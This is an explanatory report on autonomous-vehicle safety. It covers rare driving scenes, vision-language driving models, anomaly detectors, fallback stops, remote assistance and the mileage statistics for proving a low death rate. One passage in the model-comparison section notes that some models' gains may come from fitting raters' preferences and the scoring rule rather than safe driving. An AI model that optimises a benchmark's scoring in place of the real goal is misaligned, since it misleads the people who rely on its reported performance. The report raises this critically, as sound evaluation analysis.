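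Generation helps only with kinds of failure that developers already know about. Mobileye says Meteor does not target "black swan" events, meaning combinations so unusual that they will practically never recur. That is sensible for training, since a network can't learn a pattern from events that have none. But if such events together make up a large share of the risk, another part of the car has to deal with them. Mobileye reports no measured gains from either Meteor or Genario.

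*OpenLongTail* (2026) reports results by type of rare scene. It adds recorded and generated long-tail scenes to a driving model's training data, then tests the model's driving in a simulator called AlpaSim. The gains were uneven across two of the trained versions. The first scored 0.765 with uncommon vehicles and the second scored 0.735, but the first did slightly worse with cyclists and in work zones. Both collided in 12.5 percent of runs at complex intersections and in no runs with cyclists, uncommon vehicles or work zones.

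Those zero collision rates are hard to interpret because they may come from very few runs. A rate of 12.5 percent could mean one collision in eight runs, and a car that crashes once in 50 runs could easily complete eight without a collision. Simulated runs cost less than real ones, so more of them could fix this weakness, but the current result is far from showing that the system misses only once in tens of thousands of encounters.

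### Pretrained vision-language models

Large vision-language models learn from images and text on a huge range of subjects before being adapted to driving. Donkeys are very rare in driving recordings but common in photographs, so this pretraining can supply thousands of examples of things a fleet has rarely recorded. Liu and Feng consider such pretraining a promising way to make up for missing data, but warn that the models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently describe things that aren't there.

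The two best published scores on Waymo's hidden test set come from models of this type. *DriveMA* (2026) starts from Qwen3.5 models, trains them on 240,000 questions and answers about driving, and then has them practise on 479 scenes scored by experts. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) leaves the pretrained driving model Alpamayo 1.5 unchanged and adjusts only how strongly its reasoning guides its planned path. Alpamayo learned to drive with different cameras on a different vehicle, so its high score is a good sign that what it learned carries over to unfamiliar data.

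| System | Main approach | Score on rare scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | small image network | 7.543 |
| AutoVLA | vision-language model | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | path generator | 7.717 |
| HMVLM | vision-language model | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | path generator | 7.779 |
| Poutine | vision-language model | 7.986 |
| DriveMA | vision-language model | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted guidance | vision-language model | 8.135 |

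Pretraining is not the whole explanation, because AutoVLA barely beats a small network with no language model. One difference is that AutoVLA was trained in its final stage to reduce its distance from the recorded path, while Poutine and DriveMA were trained to raise the benchmark score itself. Some of the later gains may come from learning the raters' preferences and the scoring rule, which is useful only to the extent that these match safe driving.

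An average score also hides the worst plans. If 5 percent of a model's plans got the minimum of 4 and the rest averaged 8.35, the average would be about 8.135. A plan gets the minimum for serious errors, such as turning right in a scene where every rated path turns left. For safety, the share of plans at the minimum in each category would be more useful than the average, and a model's developers could calculate it from the same test.

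*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* assembled 1,000 rare scenes from 15 data sources to measure how much a pretrained model forgets when developers adapt it to driving. A language model extracted the elements of each scene from its written description, the researchers ranked the scenes by how rare those elements are, and people checked the results. Developers can use such a test to check whether a model that could recognise a donkey before training on millions of ordinary streets can still do so afterwards.

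## Noticing an unfamiliar scene and falling back safely

If training can't cover every rare scene, a car needs another way to handle the ones it has not learned. It can check whether a scene looks unfamiliar and, if so, slow down, stop or request help from a person. Detecting that a scene is strange should be easier than understanding it. But the detector has to catch most strange scenes without raising false alarms in ordinary ones, which are far more common.

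Rahmani and colleagues separate online detection, which runs while the car drives, from offline detection, which searches recordings afterwards. An offline false alarm wastes a little of a reviewer's time, but an online one changes how the car drives.

### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

Most detectors reduce an input *x* to a single score, δ(*x*), and compare it with a threshold, λ. Schmidt and colleagues count *x* as familiar if δ(*x*) ≥ λ and as out-of-distribution if δ(*x*) < λ. Engineers choose λ, and detectors differ in how they calculate δ.

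The simplest score is the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class *k* a raw score *z*ₖ and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The confidence is the highest class probability. Raw scores of 8 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for sign give a confidence of 99.7 percent. Scores of 2, −4 and −5 give the same confidence, even though the support for every class is much weaker, because confidence depends only on the differences between scores. A variant called the energy score keeps this information by using log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z*ⱼ is the raw score for class j. It is about 8 in the first case and 2 in the second.

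Another method measures how far a new image is from the training data in feature space. The inner layers of a network turn an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and similar images usually get similar lists. The detector can measure the distance from the new list to its nearest neighbours in the training data, or fit bell-shaped distributions to the training lists and calculate the density at the new one. Schmidt and colleagues use both techniques to detect changes that affect the whole image, such as fog. They look for new objects separately, because an object such as an unknown animal changes only a small part of the image.

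A detector can also use disagreement between models as a sign that a scene is unfamiliar. Developers might train five networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The shared data make the networks tend to agree on familiar scenes, but their answers can differ on unfamiliar ones. This takes about five times the computing power of a single network, and all five may still agree on a wrong answer if their training data have a gap.

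Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the copy a network rebuilds after compressing it into a few numbers. A network trained only on ordinary streets should rebuild an unfamiliar object poorly. The method works less well when the unfamiliar object is visually simple. A network may rebuild the blank side of an overturned truck almost perfectly but rebuild ordinary leaves poorly.

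### Results on road-anomaly benchmarks

Researchers compare detectors on road images that contain unfamiliar objects. They typically train a network on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes labelled with 19 classes, and test it on objects outside those classes. According to *SAFe* (2026), the benchmark SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for larger unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road. Fishyscapes has a "Static" set, with objects pasted into street images, and a "Lost & Found" set of real photographs of small items on the road.

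Three measures are common, all calculated over pixels:

- Average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous. The measure averages it over all thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 100.
- AuROC, the chance that a random anomalous pixel gets a stranger score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50 percent.
- FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the anomalous ones. Lower is better.

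The best anomaly detection results are now very good. *LARAD* (2026) reports an average precision of 96.6 and an FPR95 of 2.5 percent on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, where UNO's FPR95 is slightly lower at 2.0 percent. On Fishyscapes Static, LARAD's FPR95 is only 0.04 percent. It still has more trouble with small real objects, and its average precision on Lost & Found is 77.8, compared with 93.6 for PixOOD.

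Simple scores do far worse than newer methods. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) compares methods by F1\*, a score out of 100 based on how many whole objects a method finds and how many it falsely reports. On small road obstacles, plain confidence and a standard feature-distance score both got less than 12, while Mask2Anomaly, a newer method, got 69.8. Methods like Mask2Anomaly divide the image into regions and look for those that fit none of the known classes.

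Many of these methods also train on examples of unfamiliar objects, so their scores partly reflect how closely the test objects resemble the examples. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids retraining and still reaches an average precision of 92.8 on the anomaly track. On Lost & Found it reaches 75.0, but only with extra text prompts for unfamiliar objects, and such prompts help most with objects that someone anticipated.

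Pixel measures can also hide a complete miss. Suppose an image contains a cow covering 20,000 pixels and a brick covering 500. A detector that finds all of the cow and none of the brick catches 97.6 percent of the anomalous pixels. An FPR95 of 2.5 percent in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels means about 26,000 false positives. If they are scattered along the edges of objects, a filter can remove them, but they could also form a patch larger than the cow. OoDIS extends both benchmarks that *SAFe* uses and addresses the problem by scoring objects separately.

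### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

The benchmarks consist of images chosen for their anomalies. In ordinary driving, unfamiliar scenes are much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means.

Suppose one scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar. A detector catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the familiar ones. Out of 10 million scenes, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises about 500,000 false alarms, more than 5,000 for each unfamiliar scene it catches.

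In general, if a share π of scenes is unfamiliar, *t* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is true is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

Here it is about 0.02 percent. If one scene in ten were unfamiliar, the same detector's alarms would be correct 68 percent of the time.

Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more unfamiliar scenes. The table assumes that the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow two bell curves of equal width. Real scores don't follow such regular curves, but the trade-off is similar.

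| False alarms on familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes caught | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 5,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 83% | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 58% | 170 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16% | 6 |

Even in the bottom row, most alarms are false, and the detector now misses five in six unfamiliar scenes. Requiring an alarm on several frames in a row removes brief errors, but a strange shop window can trigger an alarm on every frame. Some true alarms flag objects that pose no problem for the car. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of an unusual object far from the drivable area.

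The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on the length of a scene and on how the car responds. If a scene is a mile of driving, a 5 percent rate means one false alarm every 20 miles. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph for ten seconds each time would add about three seconds to the trip, which passengers would barely notice. Stopping in the lane each time would be a serious nuisance and sometimes a danger. If a scene is one second long, there is a false alarm every 20 seconds, and even slowing down would be too disruptive.

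### Confident mistakes and new combinations

A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether a scene is unfamiliar, partly because ordinary training never rewards the network for giving no answer. Every training image has a label from a fixed list, and the network's probabilities have to add up to 1 even if nothing on the list fits. Koopman writes that machine learning tends by nature to be overconfident on edge cases.

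A tiny model shows how this happens. Suppose a network classifies roads as dry or wet from one measurement, *x*, which is about −1 on dry roads and 1 on wet ones. After training, it calculates

P(wet) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4*x*)).

The network's confidence is 98.2 percent for a typical wet road and 73 percent for a damp road at *x* = 0.25, where the lower figure usefully reflects the uncertainty. For a flooded road at *x* = 3, far outside the training data, its confidence is 99.9994 percent. This is higher than for any road in the training data because the flooded road lies further from the boundary between the network's two classes. Large networks built from the most common type of unit behave similarly far from their training data.

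A feature-distance detector would catch this flood, since 3 is far from 1. But it depends on features that the network learned for another purpose. Koopman notes that a system with the yellow-clothing gap described earlier can treat anything yellow as a road sign. If its features mainly record colour, those of a person in a yellow raincoat will be close to those of many training examples of signs, and the distance score will be normal.

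New combinations of familiar things, such as the worker holding a portable stop sign, are even harder to detect. Koopman adds the example of a student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. The network may recognise every object with justified confidence, so a detector that examines each one separately can miss the unusual combination.

Schmidt and colleagues count known objects in unusual places or numbers as possible corner cases. But they note that a network whose output doesn't depend on location will treat a misplaced object as ordinary. Developers usually want that property, because a car should recognise a pedestrian anywhere in the image, but it discards the information that the pedestrian is somewhere strange.

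Checking combinations directly brings back the false-alarm problem. A thousand kinds of object can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Even a huge dataset will lack most of these groups, and nearly all the missing ones are harmless.

### Slowing down

Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. Something about the scene seemed odd, so he slowed down, which reduced the risk before he understood what was wrong. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see, and driving between the person and the dog would have snagged the leash.

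Slowing down is a good response when a detector raises many false alarms, because it does little harm and helps with many kinds of hazard. At a constant braking rate, the distance a car needs to stop after the brakes engage is proportional to the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts that distance to a quarter. The car also gets more time to collect sensor data before it reaches the hazard.

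Slowing down only postpones the decision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which Waymo's cars, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The perception system had detected the hazard, but the car's response was too weak. On a freeway, a car that slows sharply also risks being hit from behind.

### Reaching a minimal risk condition

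When a vehicle cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox and Motional described similar fallbacks for their cars.

A stopped car can still be in the way, so the "minimal" risk is relative. Stopping at once requires little understanding of the scene but may leave the car in a traffic lane. Pulling over clears the lane but requires the car to find a free space and a safe path to it. A car that is stopping because its perception has failed may be unable to do that. Waymo has built a tool that lets a trained employee prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used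 the tool outside training.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how the second kind of stop can go wrong. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 mph, causing further severe injuries.

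Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It had also lost track of the woman, although a side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout. Had the software been right, pulling out of traffic would have been sensible. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this.

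The car was right to stop at first, and the harm from dragging came when it then tried to reach a supposedly safer place. A rule to stay put after hitting anyone would have prevented that harm, even without better perception of what was under the car, provided the car knew it had hit a person. But a stationary car can also block an ambulance or get hit by other traffic.

Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars are meant to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. In January 2026, one hit a student in Santa Monica and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The student reported minor injuries. Waiting for a person gives someone a chance to look under the car before it moves.

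### A simple checker with a veto

The learned software that plans a car's path is too complex to verify completely. Engineers can pair it with a much simpler checker that tests each path the planner proposes against a few fixed rules. If a path fails, the car brakes or follows a backup path. Engineers can then analyse the checker thoroughly and rely less on the planner.

For a stationary obstacle, the rule can be that the gap ahead must be at least

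*d* = *v*ρ + *v*² / (2*b*),

where *v* is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time and *b* its braking rate. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 20 feet per second squared, the car needs about 70 feet. If the planner wants to continue toward a pedestrian 60 feet ahead, the checker vetoes the plan. But if the pedestrian is missing from the list of objects, the same calculation approves the plan at any distance.

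Wrong predictions cause a milder version of the problem. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software did not place the woman in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, so a checker using the same data would not have vetoed the car's motion earlier. The car was then about 97 feet away at 44 mph, and the rule requires 136 feet. Based on the figures above, a veto at that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 27 mph.

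A checker is more useful if it has its own perception. It might, for example, brake for any solid surface that the lidar detects in the planned path, without trying to classify it. It would then brake for an overturned truck or an animal that appeared in no training image. It might also brake for steam or road spray, so designers have to decide how strong a reflection must be to trigger braking.

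No check of this kind covers hazards that can be recognized only by understanding what is happening in the scene. When a school bus unloads children on the far side of the road, the car's path may be clear, so a checker that only tests for collisions will let the car drive past.

### Remote assistance

People can supply some of the missing understanding. In remote assistance, a car sends a question or a proposed plan to a remote worker, who answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another. The software normally keeps control of the steering and brakes, but Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

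Koopman argues that, outside tightly restricted conditions, robotaxis are not currently viable without this help. He gives four conditions for it to work:

- The car has to know when to ask.
- The assistant needs to understand the situation.
- The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve it.
- The assistant must rarely make mistakes, because the car may have no way to correct them.

Deciding when to ask for help requires solving the same detection problem. If the network assigns high confidence to a wrong output, it sends no request, and the assistants never see the scene. Koopman considers this problem far from solved.

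A remote assistant may need more than live video to understand the situation. They may need to know whether a person on the ground was hit or merely tripped, whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether something is under the wheels. Koopman estimates that working this out can take tens of seconds or longer. Waymo reports an average of "a matter of seconds" from request to answer. Both can be right, since the average includes many simple requests and is a poor guide to how long the hardest ones take.

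*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, concentrates on the delay in the data link. Average one-way delays at the companies that answered ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's were 150 for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. At 30 mph, a car travels about four feet in that extra tenth of a second. It travels 220 feet in the five seconds a person might take to judge the scene, so the thinking time matters far more. Remote assistance therefore cannot help when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road, and Waymo writes that it does not design requests for avoiding collisions.

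Even when there is enough time for remote help, a company may forbid assistants from moving a car remotely because doing so carries its own risks. The car then has to wait for someone to reach it.

### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

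A driverless Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, four human-driven cars passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past with the bus's stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The Austin school district reported several such events, including this one, and as of March 2026 the NTSB had not determined the cause.

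Koopman's first condition held here, because the car stopped and asked the right question, but the fourth failed. The car would have done better to ignore the answer or not ask at all.

All the companies assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but his office's report argues that what happened in Austin casts doubt on this. The assurance is plausible for some errors, such as a suggested path through a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. But when the car requests help because it can't reliably tell whether the bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the reply. Koopman makes the same point about an assistant who misjudges the colour of a traffic light.

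Two other possible explanations in the report are that the assistant had no US driver's licence and that the connection was slow, but neither is convincing so far. The assistant was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the assistant's answer, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car moved.

A better safeguard would be to treat the two possible answers differently. Suppose assistants answer 1,000 such questions, and wrongly reply "No" in 1 percent of the 900 cases where the signals are active. The cars would illegally pass nine buses. If the cars instead waited until the signals clearly stopped, they would pass none illegally but would wait unnecessarily 100 times. A company could also require two assistants to agree before a car passes a bus, although two people watching the same unclear video may make the same mistake.

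### How often cars ask for help

Nobody outside the companies knows how often driverless cars need this help. Markey's office asked seven companies for the rate, and all seven refused to give it. Waymo called the number a trade secret, but wrote that requests per mile have fallen over time and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by March 2026. Its cars evidently got better at driving round obstacles, but Motional didn't give a total, so the percentages don't show whether remote interactions became less frequent overall.

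Staffing figures set a rough upper limit on how often the cars can ask for human help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles a week. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, or about 340 miles of driving per assistant per hour. Human Progress takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for human input.

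The ratio rules out continuous remote driving, but it is weaker evidence about how often cars request help. If each answer took 30 seconds, an assistant could give 120 an hour, or one for every three miles of driving. The average Waymo trip was about ten miles, so the staffing would allow about three answers per trip. The real number may be far lower, since assistants also have other work and need spare time for surges such as the San Francisco blackout.

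By the same figures, a detector that raised a false alarm every 20 miles would send each assistant 17 requests an hour, which is manageable if most are easy. At an average speed of 30 mph, a false alarm every 20 seconds of driving would send each assistant about 2,000 requests an hour. Human help is therefore practical only if the detector raises few false alarms or the car resolves most alarms by itself.

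Other companies' ratios are no more informative about individual requests. Human Progress reports that Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, had one remote operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of that year. According to a 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a former Waymo operator reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day. That figure dates from 2021 and can't be turned into a rate without the number of cars or miles involved.

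The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces the state's April 2026 rules, which include standards for remote assistants and new reporting of system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, along with miles travelled. These reports should show how often cars get stuck. To judge whether cars request help at the right times, regulators would also need to know how many requests cars make, what share assistants answer wrongly, and how often cars fail to request help in dangerous situations.

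## How much driving it takes to demonstrate a low failure rate

Detectors, checkers and remote assistants all fail sometimes, and multiplying their failure rates assumes that they fail independently, which may not be true. The direct way to learn how often the whole car fails is to drive it and count the failures. US drivers covered about 91 million miles for every person killed in 2025, so measuring a death rate this way takes an enormous amount of driving.

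### The zero-failure formula

If failures happen at random at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *T* miles without one is again exp(−*rT*). If *T* is 3/*r*, the chance is about 5 percent, so a car with a failure rate of *r* or worse would get that far without a failure at most one time in 20.

To show with confidence *C* that the rate is below *r*, the chance of a lucky run has to be no more than 1 − *C*. Solving exp(−*rT*) ≤ 1 − *C* for the distance gives

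*T* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this kind of calculation to the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, and

*T* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles.

The required distance depends on how much confidence people want. At 50 percent, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, it falls to 64 million miles, and at 99 percent it rises to 422 million. These distances assume that no deaths occur during the driving. If one does, the car needs 435 million miles to support the same claim at 95 percent confidence, and if two do, it needs 578 million.

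"95 percent confidence" means that a car that wasn't safe enough would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a car that passed has a 95 percent probability of being safe enough. Working out that probability also requires some estimate of how likely the car was to be safe enough before the test.

### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

Driving without a failure gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate, developers have to observe some failures. After *x* deaths, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*x* of the estimated death rate, so getting within 20 percent takes 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

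Proving that a car is safer than human drivers takes even longer if the difference is modest. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car with a death rate 20 percent below the human rate would have to drive 5 billion miles for a 50 percent chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance. The last column below converts their figures to driving time at four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026.

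| Goal, at 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for deaths | Time needed for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 3.9 million | 275 million | 16 months |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20 percent | 125 million | 8.8 billion | 42 years |
| Show that a car 20 percent better than humans is better | 161 million | 11 billion | 55 years |

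Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, which is why Waymo can already show a clear difference in injury crashes.

Large improvements are much easier to prove than small ones. Proving a 5 percent reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. A car that reduced deaths by 80 percent would have an 87 percent chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which is enough to demonstrate a rate below the human one. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports Koopman's estimate that Waymo will need around 2 billion miles for a clear comparison. By RAND's formula, that distance would usually be enough to detect a reduction of about 40 percent.

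### Two results from 1993

Software engineers studied this problem long before driverless taxis. In 1993 Butler and Finelli examined three ways to establish the failure rate of life-critical software and rejected all of them. Direct testing would take far too long. Models that extrapolate from a declining failure rate would still need too much testing to show that the rate is low enough. Combining several programs raises the independence problem described earlier.

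To meet aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour under the zero-failure formula, one copy of the software would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing, or a thousand copies for 340 years. The human death rate on the road is about 400 times higher than that limit, so a large taxi fleet can just barely drive far enough to show that it matches the human rate.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of evidence. Suppose the assessor initially treats every possible rate as equally plausible. After *T* miles without a failure, the probability of driving another *t* miles without one is

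*T* / (*T* + *t*).

For *t* = *T* this probability is one half, so a car with a perfect record has only an even chance of repeating it. For a 95 percent chance, *t* can be no more than *T*/19. After 275 million perfect miles, a car would have a 95 percent chance of driving about the next 14 million perfectly.

It is difficult to know that software is highly reliable, but neither paper implies that such software can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation suggests a way to make reliability easier to establish, because an assessor with good reasons to expect a low failure rate needs less evidence from testing.

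### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian calculation requires a starting probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify that much detail, and when a test produces no failures, those details can largely determine the answer.

The method in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) requires much less from the assessor, who states only a target rate ε, well below the rate *r* that the test has to demonstrate, and a probability θ that the car already meets ε. Many complete sets of prior beliefs fit those two numbers, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

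For a test without failures, the worst case is simple. If the car meets the target, it only just does, so its rate is ε. If it doesn't, its rate is barely above *r*, which makes it as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable car. The chances of a perfect run are then exp(−ε*T*) for the good car and exp(−*rT*) for the bad one. By Bayes' theorem, confidence in the good car after the test is

*C* = θ × exp(−ε*T*) / [θ × exp(−ε*T*) + (1 − θ) × exp(−*rT*)],

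and solving for the distance gives

*T* = ln[*C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*)θ)] / (*r* − ε).

Zhao and colleagues took RAND's human death rate as *r* and set the target a hundred times lower. With 90 percent prior confidence, the car needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 percent confidence. With 10 percent prior confidence, it needs 476 million. The formula also gives the distances for other starting points:

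| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at even odds ends up almost exactly at RAND's figure. One who is already 95 percent sure needs no further evidence, so the difficulty lies in justifying that initial confidence. A rate a hundred times below the human one is one death every 9 billion miles, and being 90 percent sure of that before road testing is a very strong claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop. But a monitor that fails to detect a pedestrian won't stop for one, so the claim also has to cover what the monitor can perceive.

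A more modest target makes the test longer. If the assessor is 90 percent sure only that the car is twice as safe as human drivers, the required distance doubles to 137 million miles.

The method also accounts for failures, and a single death greatly increases the mileage required. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines can always fail. After one death, the most pessimistic reading is that a car meeting the target would have had this minimum rate. A death would then be almost impossible, so the fact that one happened is strong evidence that the car misses the target. Under their theorem, an assessor who started at 90 percent would need about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. Much of that increase comes from the assumed minimum, so it is better read as a sign of how fragile the 69 million figure is than as a practical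 requirement.

### What weakens a proof based on miles

All these calculations assume one car with one failure rate, but developers keep changing the software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad release could make a safe car dangerous overnight.

Taken literally, that rule would make proof impossible for any software still under development. Waymo's cars drove about 101 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 17 million a month. If Waymo released a major update every month, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

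Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It points out that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine data on systems from several manufacturers, and that most of its miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Pooling is a fair way to measure how the technology has performed so far, but it doesn't show that next month's release is safe. For that, Waymo relies on a separate safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

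Zhao and colleagues suggest that miles driven with earlier software might still count. If a simple safety subsystem catches most of the learned software's errors, the overall failure rate could stay roughly constant while the learned software changes. They concede that this is an approximation, since a new version makes different errors and the subsystem may not catch them as well.

Developers can also track disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the software, because they are more frequent than crashes. Zhao and colleagues fitted software-reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. After they corrected the models for past forecasting errors, the forecasts were good enough to help plan further tests. But fewer disengagements don't necessarily mean a safer car, because a driver who trusts the software more may fail to take over when necessary.

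The miles also come from particular roads. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none with much snow, and excludes freeways. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity research centre and co-wrote the "curse of rarity" paper, told Zipper that most of the driving was on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Even a perfect record there would be weak evidence of safety on a snowy highway at 65 mph.

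Injury rates also depend on how many people are in the car. Koopman notes that Waymo's cars in California are empty for about half their mileage. If they carry one passenger the rest of the time, they average half a person on board, compared with one and a half in a taxi with a human driver. He would therefore expect a third as much harm to people inside, even if Waymo's cars and the taxis crashed equally often.

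The death rate for human driving also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell back to 1.10 in 2025. The drop since 2021 is 20 percent, as large as the improvement RAND's 11-billion-mile test is meant to detect. A fleet that was 20 percent safer than human drivers at the start of such a test could be no safer than them by the end.

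Changing the comparison group can reverse the result. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, disputes a report's claim that Waymo's cars would cause more deaths and serious injuries in New York than the city's existing for-hire vehicles. The report compared Waymo with professional drivers in one city instead of everyone on the road. RAND's national figure, by contrast, is too broad because it includes motorcyclists, who died at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles.

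### Deaths in crashes involving driverless cars

When RAND published its report, Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, just short of RAND's 275 million, but it did so by carrying paying passengers. RAND had said test fleets could not cover that distance before release, and that still looks right, because most of the evidence came after the cars were in public service.

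The run was not free of deaths. Public reports describe two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in that period, and a third soon afterwards:

- **San Francisco, 19 January 2025.** An empty Waymo car had stopped at a red light when a speeding, human-driven SUV hit the line of waiting vehicles. One person and a dog died, and five people were injured, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. As Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area, this was the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.
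- **Tempe, 14 September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that, by the company's account, was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and fled, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.
- **Dallas, 7 August 2026.** A car hit a man and he was thrown into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo car was unoccupied, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, adds.

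Human drivers set off the San Francisco and Dallas crashes. In Tempe, a motorcyclist hit the Waymo car, and a human driver then hit the motorcyclist. Uber's 2018 crash doesn't belong on the list, because that car had a safety driver.

Waymo's rates for crashes with a serious injury or death provide a check on the count of fatal crashes. They imply about three such crashes through June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. So the count of two above could be missing at most one fatal crash, unless Waymo couldn't obtain a police report. Dallas is outside the five areas in this dataset.

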